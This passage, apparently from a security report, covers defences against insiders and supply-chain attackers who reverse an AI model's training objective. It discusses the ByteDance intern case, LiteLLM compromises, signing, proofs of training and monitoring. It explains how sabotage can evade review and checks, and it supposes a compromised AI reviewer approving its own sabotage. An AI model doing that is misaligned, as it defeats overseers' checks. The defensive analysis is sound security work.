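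An insider-threat programme is most likely to catch an aggrieved employee, whose anger may show before he acts. It is less likely to catch a disciplined recruit of a foreign intelligence service who does good work and never complains. It does not cover developers of outside libraries. An AI agent has no background to check, but alerts for unusual activity can cover its account too.

The law also provides some deterrence, but its reach is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether that act covers employees who subvert a model using access their company gave them.

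### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of an insider interfering with model training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. On 18 October 2024, people claimed in groups on the Chinese messaging service WeChat that an intern had planted destructive code in a leading technology company's training system. ByteDance responded the next day.

The company confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had interfered with model training tasks, and said it had dismissed him in August and informed his university (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It denied that the incident had affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. It also called the rumours of 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", but gave no figure of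 its own. Rogelberg's headline presents $10 million in damage as fact, although the article attributes the sum to social media posts.

In an internal notice to staff on 5 November, reported in 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, ByteDance said the intern had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the training tasks of a research project. It said he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources.

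Accounts of how the intern did it remain allegations. Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, relays a report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face to put destructive code into models that colleagues shared. Training then gave unstable and disappointing results, and the machine-learning team could not find the cause. Two other claims have weaker support. Social media posts said the intern sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing about it. An anonymous commenter quoted by Futurism said the sabotage lasted several months and wasted all of the team's research in that time. ByteDance has confirmed neither claim.

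ByteDance then sued Tian Keyu for 8 million yuan, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), which describes a claim of this size against an intern as unusual in China. ByteDance also wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses, as Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. A ByteDance insider told Chinese media that Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern, and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him.

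The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian about his new company. The court found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages. Bloomberg had seen the ruling, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian now admits he acted wrongly, but he describes a narrower act than the company's notice did. In the interview, which IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* also summarises, he says he shut down a program that another intern was running, to free computing power for other researchers.

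The reported finding of a breach of contract doesn't show whether the breach was stopping a colleague's job or altering the code of shared models. No account of the case describes a reversed objective, and the erratic training results in Jiemian's version point to ordinary sabotage.

In both versions, however, an intern could interfere with work that was not his. An unnamed industry insider quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* blamed a lack of "permission isolation", which is close to what this section calls least privilege. The insider thought real-time monitoring could catch people abusing their permissions, but said it takes a good deal of money and coordination between departments. This is one anonymous opinion, though it fits the facts that ByteDance and Tian agree on.

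If Jiemian's account is right, the case also shows a risk of sharing model files. Some common file formats for saved models can carry code that runs when a colleague loads the file. Anyone who can change a shared model may therefore be able to run code under a colleague's account, including an account that can edit the reward. If a company restricts access to its source code but lets everyone change its model files, an attacker could use those files to get around the restriction.

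### Banerjee and Aarne's infrastructure controls

Few ready-made lists of controls against tampering exist. Banerjee and Aarne contrast this with theft, for which the American research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights (the model's learned parameters) that describes the likely attackers and sets out levels of security to match them. They say there is no equivalent framework for protecting models against tampering.

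The gap matters because some defences against theft don't work against an attack that reverses the training objective. A thief has to move the weights out of the company's systems, which for a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter means transferring two terabytes. The company can limit or watch for transfers that large. An attacker who reverses the objective needs to send in only a few bytes and doesn't have to take anything out.

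Their own proposals cover three parts of the pipeline. For model weights, they want more than one person to authorise a model's release, and someone independent to verify that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. The log should include who approved the release, what tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave. They would also like developers to save the model's state at every training step, along with that step's data, settings and loss, but they concede that storage would become a bottleneck. If each copy of the weights takes two terabytes, 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes with weights alone.

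Proposed safeguards for training data include limits on who can modify a dataset, approval by several people for each modification, and storage that nobody can overwrite. Developers should also keep copies in different places, record every filter or transformation they apply, and examine data from outside suppliers more closely. These measures would make it much harder to swap the columns in a preference dataset after people have labelled it. They would help less if a supplier delivered the dataset with the columns already swapped, because the storage would preserve the wrong labels.

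The third part is the software that filters harmful material out of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve changes to it, and different teams to work on different stages so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that dividing the work this way lowers productivity, may make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who do know the whole pipeline. They also suggest "canary testing", in which developers plant known malicious samples and check that the filters still catch them.

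The three parts don't include the code that sets the objective, but most of the controls would be easy to extend to it, because a reward function is much smaller than a dataset of trillions of words and changes less often.

The main obstacle is lost productivity. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes", and that this friction keeps companies from adopting them. Researchers try new rewards all the time, and making them wait a day for approval for each one would slow the work or tempt people to bypass the rule. A company could reduce the burden by exempting small experiments and applying the full rules only to runs whose output might go into a released model. It would then need to prevent anyone from promoting a checkpoint from an experiment without repeating the training under the full rules.

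Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against disgruntled employees and criminal groups with around ten skilled people and up to $1 million. The middle level would protect against about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The highest would protect against 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion, which they say involves unsolved research problems. The ByteDance case involved an aggrieved intern, who belongs at the lowest level, so it is weak evidence of how well a company would withstand an attack by a state.

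### Reviewers who miss the minus sign

Two-person approval works only if the second person notices the fault. A reversed sign is easy to miss because the reviewer usually sees only the changed lines, which don't show whether the code as a whole maximizes or minimizes the objective. Deleting a minus sign may look like a correction. An insider can also hide the change in a large, useful cleanup of the code and describe everything except the reversal.

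Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope, because they tend to miss the same changes. They read the same description, see the same passing tests and may each rely on the other to check the details. Suppose each reviewer misses a reversed sign 30% of the time. Two reviewers would both miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 30% of the time if they always missed the same changes.

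A company could measure how often its own reviewers miss reversed signs by adapting canary testing. It would occasionally submit a change with a reversed sign, record whether reviewers object, and automatically block the change if they don't. It would need a fair number of trials, because reviewers who miss 14% of such changes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all of the first 20.

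An automatic test can do part of the reviewer's work. In the earlier example, a reward model that gave the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other answer 0 had a loss of 0.127. A reversed loss function would give −0.127, and swapped answers would give 2.127. A test that feeds in these two scores and checks that the loss is 0.127 catches both faults, so the reviewer doesn't have to reason about signs. A better version runs one training step through the whole pipeline on a known pair and checks that the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's, which also tests the optimiser. The evaluation team should own the test, since an insider who can edit both the loss and its test can make the test pass with a faulty loss.

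A test on a known preference pair does not check the real preference data, which someone may have swapped. It also won't reveal an inversion that the attacker has limited to certain conditions, unless the known pair meets them.

### Executives who can override controls

Each of these controls has an administrator who reports to someone more senior. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can override controls and can often present unusual access as a business need. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what happens when powerful people in a company are not held accountable.

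An executive who wanted to reverse a training objective would probably need an engineer's help, since few executives edit training code. A two-person rule helps somewhat because it gives the engineer a formal reason to refuse. It fails if the executive can replace the engineer with a more willing one or order an administrator to turn the rule off.

Companies need a way to bypass approval in an emergency. Each time the bypass is used, they can immediately notify people whom the executive does not control, such as the board or an outside auditor. The executive could still make the change, but not secretly. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend exercises in which government teams try to break into a developer's systems while specialist firms try to corrupt models on isolated test equipment. The firms would begin with full access and lose some of it in each round, which would show how much a company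 must restrict access before its defenders can detect and block the attack.

### Review when AI writes the code

Human approval also takes time, and AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code that engineers can produce. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from large technology companies that AI generates 25–30% of their new code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May.

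That share alone does not show how much more code there is to review. If Anthropic's engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, and their handwritten code were now a fifth of the total, the total would have grown fivefold. They almost certainly write less by hand, so the growth is smaller. Any growth still leaves less time to review each line unless the company adds reviewers or stops reviewing some of the code.

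AI-written code weakens the two-person rule, which depends on the author understanding the change and the reviewer checking it again. When an agent writes the code, an engineer may submit it under her own name after only a glance, and a colleague may approve it assuming that she has checked it. The log then shows two people, although neither has checked that the sign is correct at each step from the label to the parameter update. For the files that set the objective, a company could treat the agent as the author and require two human reviewers.

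Requiring approval for changes to files that can reverse the training objective seems practical because those files are a small part of the codebase. Identifying them is harder. A change to a data loader or a shared utility can swap two columns without changing anything named "loss" or "reward", and an agent that edits hundreds of files a day will often edit such code.

AI models can also review code, and they can check signs repeatedly without fatigue. However, a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same errors, and if that model has been compromised, it may approve its own sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government users buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work. The same precaution makes sense for code review. It lowers the chance that the writer and the reviewer fail together, but two models trained on much the same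 public code could still make the same mistake.

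## Signed code, provenance records and proofs of training

A second person's approval covers a change as it enters the repository. The code is then built, combined with many outside libraries, and run with settings and data stored elsewhere. An attacker can interfere at any of these points without touching the approved file. Software developers use hashes, signatures and records to check that the code they run is the code someone approved. Cryptographers are trying to extend this idea to training, so that a developer could prove which calculation produced a model.

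### From hashing a file to verifying it

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. The hash of the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Deleting a minus sign from a reward function changes the hash just as completely. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so anyone who has the right hash can detect any change to the file.

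A finished model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, so one signature on the manifest covers the whole model.

The signature is necessary because an attacker who can replace a file can often replace its published hash too. The signer creates the signature by combining a secret private key with the hash. Anyone can then use the signer's public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this hash.

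Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived private keys, which are easy to lose or steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the training job proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, where a company can look for models that an insider has released in its name without permission.

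A signature identifies who vouches for a file, but not how it was made. A build system can add a provenance record, a signed statement of which code, data and settings produced the file and who ran the process. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework that became a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in 2025. With in-toto, a project owner lists the permitted steps and who may carry out each one. Every step produces a signed list of the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a verifier checks that the files one step outputs are the same files the next step takes in.

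These records are useful only if something checks them before use. The program that launches a training job can recompute each hash, check each signature against an expected identity, and compare the provenance record with a policy, such as "built by our build service from the main branch of this repository". If any check fails, the program doesn't start the job. Maruseac, who works on machine-learning supply chains at Google, also recommends verifying a model when someone uses it as input for another model. A reward model is one such input. An intruder who swapped its file for a sign-reversed copy would reverse the language model's training without editing any code.

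### Commits, libraries and builds

Git, the standard tool for tracking code, identifies each commit (a saved set of changes) by a hash that also covers the previous commit's hash, as in a tamper-evident log. Engineers can sign their commits, and a repository can reject unsigned ones. A signature ties a commit to a key rather than to a person, so a thief with an engineer's laptop, or an AI agent working under her account, can sign commits as her.

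Outside libraries need a different control, because their authors' commits never pass through the company's repository. A company can "pin" each library to an exact version. PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install libraries, warns in its *Incident Report* (2026) that a list of version numbers alone is not a secure lock file, and recommends including the hash of every package. Until 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a new file to an old release. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes PyPI's announcement in July that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. A lock file doesn't help a company that locked a library after its author had reversed a sign, because the file then preserves the bad version.

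A build turns source code into the package that runs. An isolated build runs in a fresh environment without access to other jobs' files or passwords, which makes it harder for one compromised tool to alter everything else. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades such precautions. In SLSA's *Build* track, level 1 requires a provenance record, which mainly helps with mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to be hardened, which protects against tampering during the build.

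The current version of SLSA, 1.2, also covers how code enters the repository. The last draft went out for comment in November 2025, and the final text made no further changes (SLSA, 2025). The specification explicitly excludes code quality and organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. A package's level doesn't depend on the levels of the libraries it imports, so a training program could meet level 3 while taking its loss function from a library that meets no level.

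Model signing came later than code signing. In April 2025 Google (2025), working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, launched the first stable version of a model-signing library under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It can sign models of any format and size, using Sigstore, self-signed certificates or ordinary key pairs. According to HiddenLayer, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. HiddenLayer helped develop the library, so its account isn't independent, and adoption by a catalogue doesn't show how many users verify the signatures.

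### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs send requests to many language models through one interface. It has about 23 million downloads a week, according to a security firm cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Attackers inserted malware into it twice in 2026, by different routes.

In March, attackers used a leaked publishing token to upload malicious LiteLLM packages directly to PyPI. The token had leaked through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's build process. Researchers cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* found that the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source repository, so reviewing the repository would not have revealed it. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* list a shared build environment as one of three contributing factors and say the packages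 were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports a longer exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

LiteLLM then tightened the security of its releases. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator, lists a private release repository, signed container images (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs), and an approval account tied to one office laptop. It also lists PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

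On 21 October, in the company's own words, this pipeline nevertheless "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

 

LiteLLM's account of the failure, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the attack to a master key that reached a public repository in May. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports what followed. Staff noticed the leak but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to obtain an organisation owner's GitHub token, then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens. On 21 October he switched off the protection on the release code and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm".

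Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker met this two-person requirement by starting a release with one stolen token and approving it with another. The resulting images had valid signatures, but Help Net Security reports that their build records listed the lookalike repository as the source.

The table shows how five controls would probably have fared. The first two rows assume that LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance records in March.

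| Control | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a signature from the project's own pipeline | Blocks the package | Lets it through |
| Require a provenance record naming the exact official repository | Blocks the package | Blocks the container image |
| Isolate the steps of the build | Makes the token harder to steal | Little effect |
| Install from a lock file made before the attack | Protects the user | Protects the user |
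| Wait three days before installing a new release | Protects the user | Protects the user |

Checking the repository's name works in October only because the attacker left the official repository clean. With an owner's token, he could probably have put the malware there instead, though somebody would have been more likely to notice. Revoking the leaked key in May would have stopped this attack at its start.

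An incident in March provides direct evidence for pinning dependencies. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, a deployment route that pinned them did not rely on the malicious packages.

Both attacks stole passwords and keys, and neither reversed a training objective. But some of the malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, so similar code could alter a loss function in a training job's memory.

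A three-day wait would also work less well against a library update that only reversed the sign of a loss. A researcher reported the October malware 27 minutes after its release, partly because security firms look for the behavior of programs that steal credentials. The reversed update would contact no server and steal nothing, so it could easily go unnoticed for more than three days.

### A reversed sign that passes every check

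Suppose an authorised engineer deletes the minus sign that turns a reward into a loss. She signs the commit with her own key, and the repository accepts it because the signature is valid. A colleague mistakes the change for a bug fix and approves it.

The build service fetches the commit and confirms its identifier. It installs libraries whose hashes match the lock file, packages the code in a fresh environment, and signs a provenance record. The record accurately names the right repository and branch and the approved commit.

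When the training job starts, the launcher checks the package's hash, signature and provenance record against the company's policy. Everything matches, so the job runs and trains the model to minimize its reward. The job then hashes the finished weights and signs the manifest. Before release, the deployment system confirms that the files it is about to serve match the approved checkpoint. A customer who verifies the download learns that it is exactly the model the developers created, which is what Google promises of a model signature, but the check doesn't reveal that the model was trained toward the wrong objective.

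Every check worked as designed. Each one compared a file with an earlier copy, or a key with an expected identity, and the sign in the training objective was already wrong in the earliest copy. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these bytes. Comparing hashes can't show whether the bytes make training raise or lower the reward, because that depends on what the code means.

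The same checks would have caught an intruder who deleted the minus sign after approval, either on the build server or in the stored package, unless the intruder could also sign the altered version. After a failure, investigators can also use the provenance record to find every other model built from the same code.

### Settings and labels

Much of what sets the direction of training is outside the code, so signing the code does not cover it. Options such as "maximize" and "greater_is_better" may be in a settings file or in the command that starts the job, and the preference labels are in a dataset. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore signs model files at rest but does not cover the provenance of training data. Maruseac describes dataset signatures as a later stage of the OpenSSF project.

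SLSA lists external build parameters as a separate threat. Its example is The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose attacker published software built from something other than the stated source. Training jobs have the same weakness because overrides at launch bypass the settings file. The provenance record should therefore contain the final settings rather than a hash of that file.

Those settings need a different check from code because researchers change the learning rate or batch size in almost every run, so the whole file has no single approved hash. The launcher can instead apply rules to the few settings that determine the direction of optimization. For example, it might block any run with "maximize" on unless two people have approved an exception.

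Hashing is more useful for labels because they change less often once people have entered them. A growing dataset can be split into many files, each with its own hash, so that adding comparisons doesn't change the old hashes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recomputing the hashes periodically. The best time to take the first hash is when the labeller submits an answer, since a hash taken after the labels have been swapped only protects the swapped labels.

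An intact dataset can also train a model to prefer the worse answers if the loading code reads the "rejected" column as "chosen". The provenance record therefore has to cover the loader and the column names as well as the data. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each sample of AI-written text. When a model also labels the data, it makes sense to record its instructions too, since a prompt to pick the worse answer would reverse every label.

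### The missing hash during training

A hash check compares a file's hash with a known value. This works for a finished model because the approved file stays the same for as long as the company serves it. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no known value to compare against. Banerjee and Aarne say this is why verifying integrity is much harder during training than afterwards.

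If a parameter has a value of 0.50 and a gradient of 0.20, and the learning rate is 0.1, the intended update gives 0.48 and the reversed update gives 0.52. Both results have ordinary hashes that differ from the previous value's hash, so only someone who has calculated the step can tell which result is right.

Running the same training job twice does not reliably produce the same hash. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and because they round at each step, the order can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences in training are usually tiny, but later steps can amplify them, and even one different bit produces a completely different hash.

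Hashes can still protect a checkpoint between when one job saves it and another loads it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of checkpoints together with their data sources, settings and evaluation results. Such records would reveal that someone had swapped a stored checkpoint, but not that the training updates that produced it went in the wrong direction.

### Repeating the calculation

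If nobody knows the correct hash in advance, an auditor can repeat the training computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes repeating only part of it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the training settings and the order of the data. A verifier trains from one checkpoint to the next and measures the distance between its result and the developer's saved checkpoint. Because of rounding differences, the verifier accepts any result within a set tolerance.

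Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a cheat can fabricate an acceptable record with much less computation than training takes. One way is to make every claimed step smaller than the verifier's tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01 and two models are a distance of 1 apart, a little over 100 such steps lead from one to the other, and the verifier accepts each step even though no real training connects the two models. They concluded that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning would require a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

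*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the model needs and rounds the intermediate results, so if two machines get 0.3712 and 0.3714, both round to 0.37. Rounding fails near a boundary, where 0.37499 becomes 0.37 and 0.37501 becomes 0.38. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor uses that record to round them the same way.

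This method reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Exact agreement makes hashes useful again. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can compare the hash at the halfway point and keep halving the range until they find the first step on which they disagree. For 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons. *Verde* (2025), from the computing company Gensyn, takes a related approach and fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different hardware gives identical results.

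The main drawback is that auditing every step takes roughly as much computing as the original training. A trillion-parameter model is about 8,500 times the size of the GPT-2 model used in the test. Developers of the largest models also spread the work over thousands of processors, and the order of calculations must be consistent across them too.

Checking a sample of the training run takes less storage and computation than checking every step. For a two-terabyte model, saving the weights every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run needs 200 terabytes, a thousandth of what saving them at every step would need. If the trainer secretly reversed the objective's sign throughout the run, rerunning any one of the 100 intervals would expose it. If the sign was reversed in only one interval, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

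### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check a training run without repeating it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the data, which fixes the data without revealing it. The developer then produces a proof that the declared calculation, applied to that data, gives the final weights. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the data or the weights. Most of the work falls on the developer, who has to translate the arithmetic of training into a form the proof system can handle.

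*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters took 15 minutes. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size. *zkLoRA* (2025) reports proofs for fine-tuning Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, but its method trains only a small set of added parameters, so the result is little evidence of how much computation it would take to prove a full training run.

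Cryptography that keeps data secret does not necessarily prove that a calculation was correct. In secure multiparty computation, several servers train a model together on data that none of them can read. Many such systems assume that every server follows the rules, on the argument that cheating would show up in the model's accuracy and damage the cheater's reputation. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tested this argument. A dishonest server can add an error ε to a multiplication, so that the result is x·y + ε, without knowing x or y. It can also flip the outcome of a comparison. In simulations, these small changes corrupted models with essentially no risk of detection. The paper recommends protocols that remain secure when a server cheats, though these require more computation and communication.

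Trusted hardware is much faster than a cryptographic proof. The processor hashes the software it loads, runs it in a protected area, and uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement of what it loaded. NVIDIA has offered this on its data-centre processors since the H100. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. They attributed it mainly to moving data in and out of the processor. Training on many processors moves far more data, so it could slow down more.

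The guarantee also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, TEE.fail extracted such keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's guarantee. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders but not an insider at the data centre.

### The declared objective and the intended one

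All these methods establish that a declared program, run on declared data with declared settings, produced these weights. If that program contains the reversed sign, an honest developer can still produce a valid proof of the training run. The proof would confirm that training lowered the negated loss.

A proof of training is most useful when the person who declares the objective is not the one who runs the training. A customer of an outside training service can write the loss function and keep a hash of the preference data. If the platform swapped the preferred and rejected answers on one topic, like the one in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, it could not produce a valid proof for the customer's original data. An attack is easier for an insider at the developer, who can edit the objective before anyone declares it.

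An auditor can narrow that gap by running the earlier test on a known pair of answers before requesting a proof or a second run. Swapped labels would still go undetected, because the auditor would be recomputing the run from the same swapped file.

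## Monitoring the training run for a changed objective

A training run can move the model in the wrong direction even when every signature and provenance record is valid. To notice this, developers have to watch how the model changes during the run. They already record the loss, reward and gradient size to judge whether training is going well. Some reversals distort these metrics almost at once, while others leave them unchanged.

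### What the curves can show

A reversed cross-entropy objective is usually obvious from the loss. An untrained classifier with K classes should start with a loss near ln K, which should then fall. If someone sets the optimiser to maximise, the loss rises instead. If someone negates the loss and the program records the negated value, the curve starts near −ln K and falls. An alarm for values below zero would catch this even though the curve's shape looks healthy, because cross-entropy can't be negative.

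Developers can do some of these checks before starting a long training run. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs 18 checks on a single batch of data, usually in about a second. One compares the starting loss with ln K, and another trains on the batch and fails if the loss doesn't decrease. On 191 models not used in its development, the library detected 78% of the bugs Gwardys planted. Those bugs included disconnected layers and a learning rate of zero, so the figure is only indirect evidence about reversed objectives.

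The size of the gradient is less useful because reversing a gradient doesn't change its length. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a length of 5. With cross-entropy, the gradient sizes of the normal and reversed runs differ later, once the normal run's gradient has shrunk. If every pair in a preference dataset is swapped, they may never differ, because the reversed reward model's outputs can be the exact negative of the normal model's. The reward curve also won't show the reversal if the code records the reward after flipping its sign, as may have happened in the GPT-2 accident.

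The table gives the likely effect of five reversals on the curves.

| Reversal | Recorded loss or reward | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser set to maximise cross-entropy | Loss rises above ln K | Normal at first, then stays large |
| Cross-entropy negated before recording | Loss falls below zero | Normal at first, then stays large |
| All preference pairs swapped | No change | No change |
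| Preference pairs swapped on one small topic | Little change | Little change |
| Reward negated before recording | Reward rises as usual | No clear change |

Ordinary faults give some idea of how many problems don't show up in the training curves. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before long runs. The system found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the system's own checks for stable training.

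In one case, the software that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b transposed some of its weight matrices. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed because the check tested only for stability. The model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of about 12.2. An alarm set at that level would have caught the fault at the first step.

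Other faults barely affect the curves. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), the loss and gradient size of a faulty run stayed close to those of a correct run for many steps. Even a visible problem can be missed if nobody checks the curves. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed.

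### Reference sets

A more direct test is to score the model on the reference set, whose labels developers keep outside the pipeline. For a reward model, each example is a pair of answers labeled with the one people preferred. A separate program loads a checkpoint, scores both answers in each pair, and counts how often the preferred answer gets the higher score.

Twenty pairs are enough to detect a full inversion. Suppose an honest reward model agrees with people on 75% of pairs. The probability that it gets exactly k of the 20 pairs right is

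C(20, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from 20. Adding these probabilities for k from 0 to 10 gives 0.014, so the honest model gets 10 or fewer right about 1.4% of the time. A fully reversed model is right on only 25% of pairs, or about 5 of the 20. An alarm that goes off at 10 or fewer would miss it about 0.4% of the time.

Clear-cut pairs make the test stronger. People often disagree about which answer is better, as Ziegler and colleagues found with their labellers, and an uncompromised reward model will get many of those pairs "wrong". If the developers keep only pairs on which several people agree, the uncompromised model might get 90% right, and would then score 10 or fewer about once in 140,000 tests.

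The alarm should stay off at the start of training. A reward model whose final layer still has random weights gets about half the pairs right, so it would score 10 or fewer more often than not.

Conditional inversion is much harder to detect this way. Suppose an attacker reverses the preferences on one topic that accounts for 5% of comparisons. A random reference set of 20 pairs has a 36% chance of containing no pair on that topic. Overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 72.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from random variation with 20 pairs. The developers would need about 20 pairs for each topic they want to protect, and they would have to guess which topics an attacker might choose.

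The reference labels also need their own storage and scoring code. Suppose the training pipeline's loader reads the "rejected" column as "chosen". If the monitor uses the same loader, the labels in the reference set will be swapped too, and a reversed reward model will appear to get 75% of the pairs right. To avoid this common-cause failure, the evaluation team should write and maintain its own loader and scorer. The training job should not have permission to read the reference labels, or the model could be trained on them.

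Wen and colleagues follow a similar rule at Amazon and never compare training code with a reference that the same code produced. To check the training data, for example, their system rebuilds each conversation with the model developer's official template. This showed that GLM-5.3-Flash's training software left out the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned to stop. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, the system plants that fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. The system never counts an incomplete comparison as a pass.

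The evaluation team could test a reference set by negating all of a reward model's scores on it and confirming that the alarm goes off.

### The gradient check

Reference accuracy takes time to become informative, but the direction of a training step can reveal a reversal immediately. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the reference set, and let Δθ be the change that one step makes to the model's parameters. For a small step, the expected change in the reference loss is

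g · Δθ

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A negative number means the step should improve the model on the reference set.

Suppose the model has two parameters, the reference gradient is (3, 4) and the step size is 0.01. A normal step changes the parameters by (−0.03, −0.04), so the expected change in loss is 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04), or −0.25. A reversed step changes them by (0.03, 0.04), so the expected change is +0.25.

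The monitor should calculate Δθ by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones. It should not rely on the gradient that the training code reports, because PyTorch's "maximize" setting reverses the direction later, inside the optimiser. Subtraction also captures how the optimiser scales the step. The Adam optimiser, for instance, makes its first step about the same size for every parameter. With Adam, a normal first step in the example would be about (−0.01, −0.01), giving an expected change of −0.07, while a reversed step would give +0.07.

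This check can detect fully swapped preferences, which the loss curve can't. At the start of training, the reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores. If the truly preferred answer's score then rises slightly, the loss on an honest record falls by about half that increase, while the loss on a swapped record rises by the same amount. The swapped data therefore push the reward model in almost exactly the wrong direction from the first step, when its accuracy is still near 50%.

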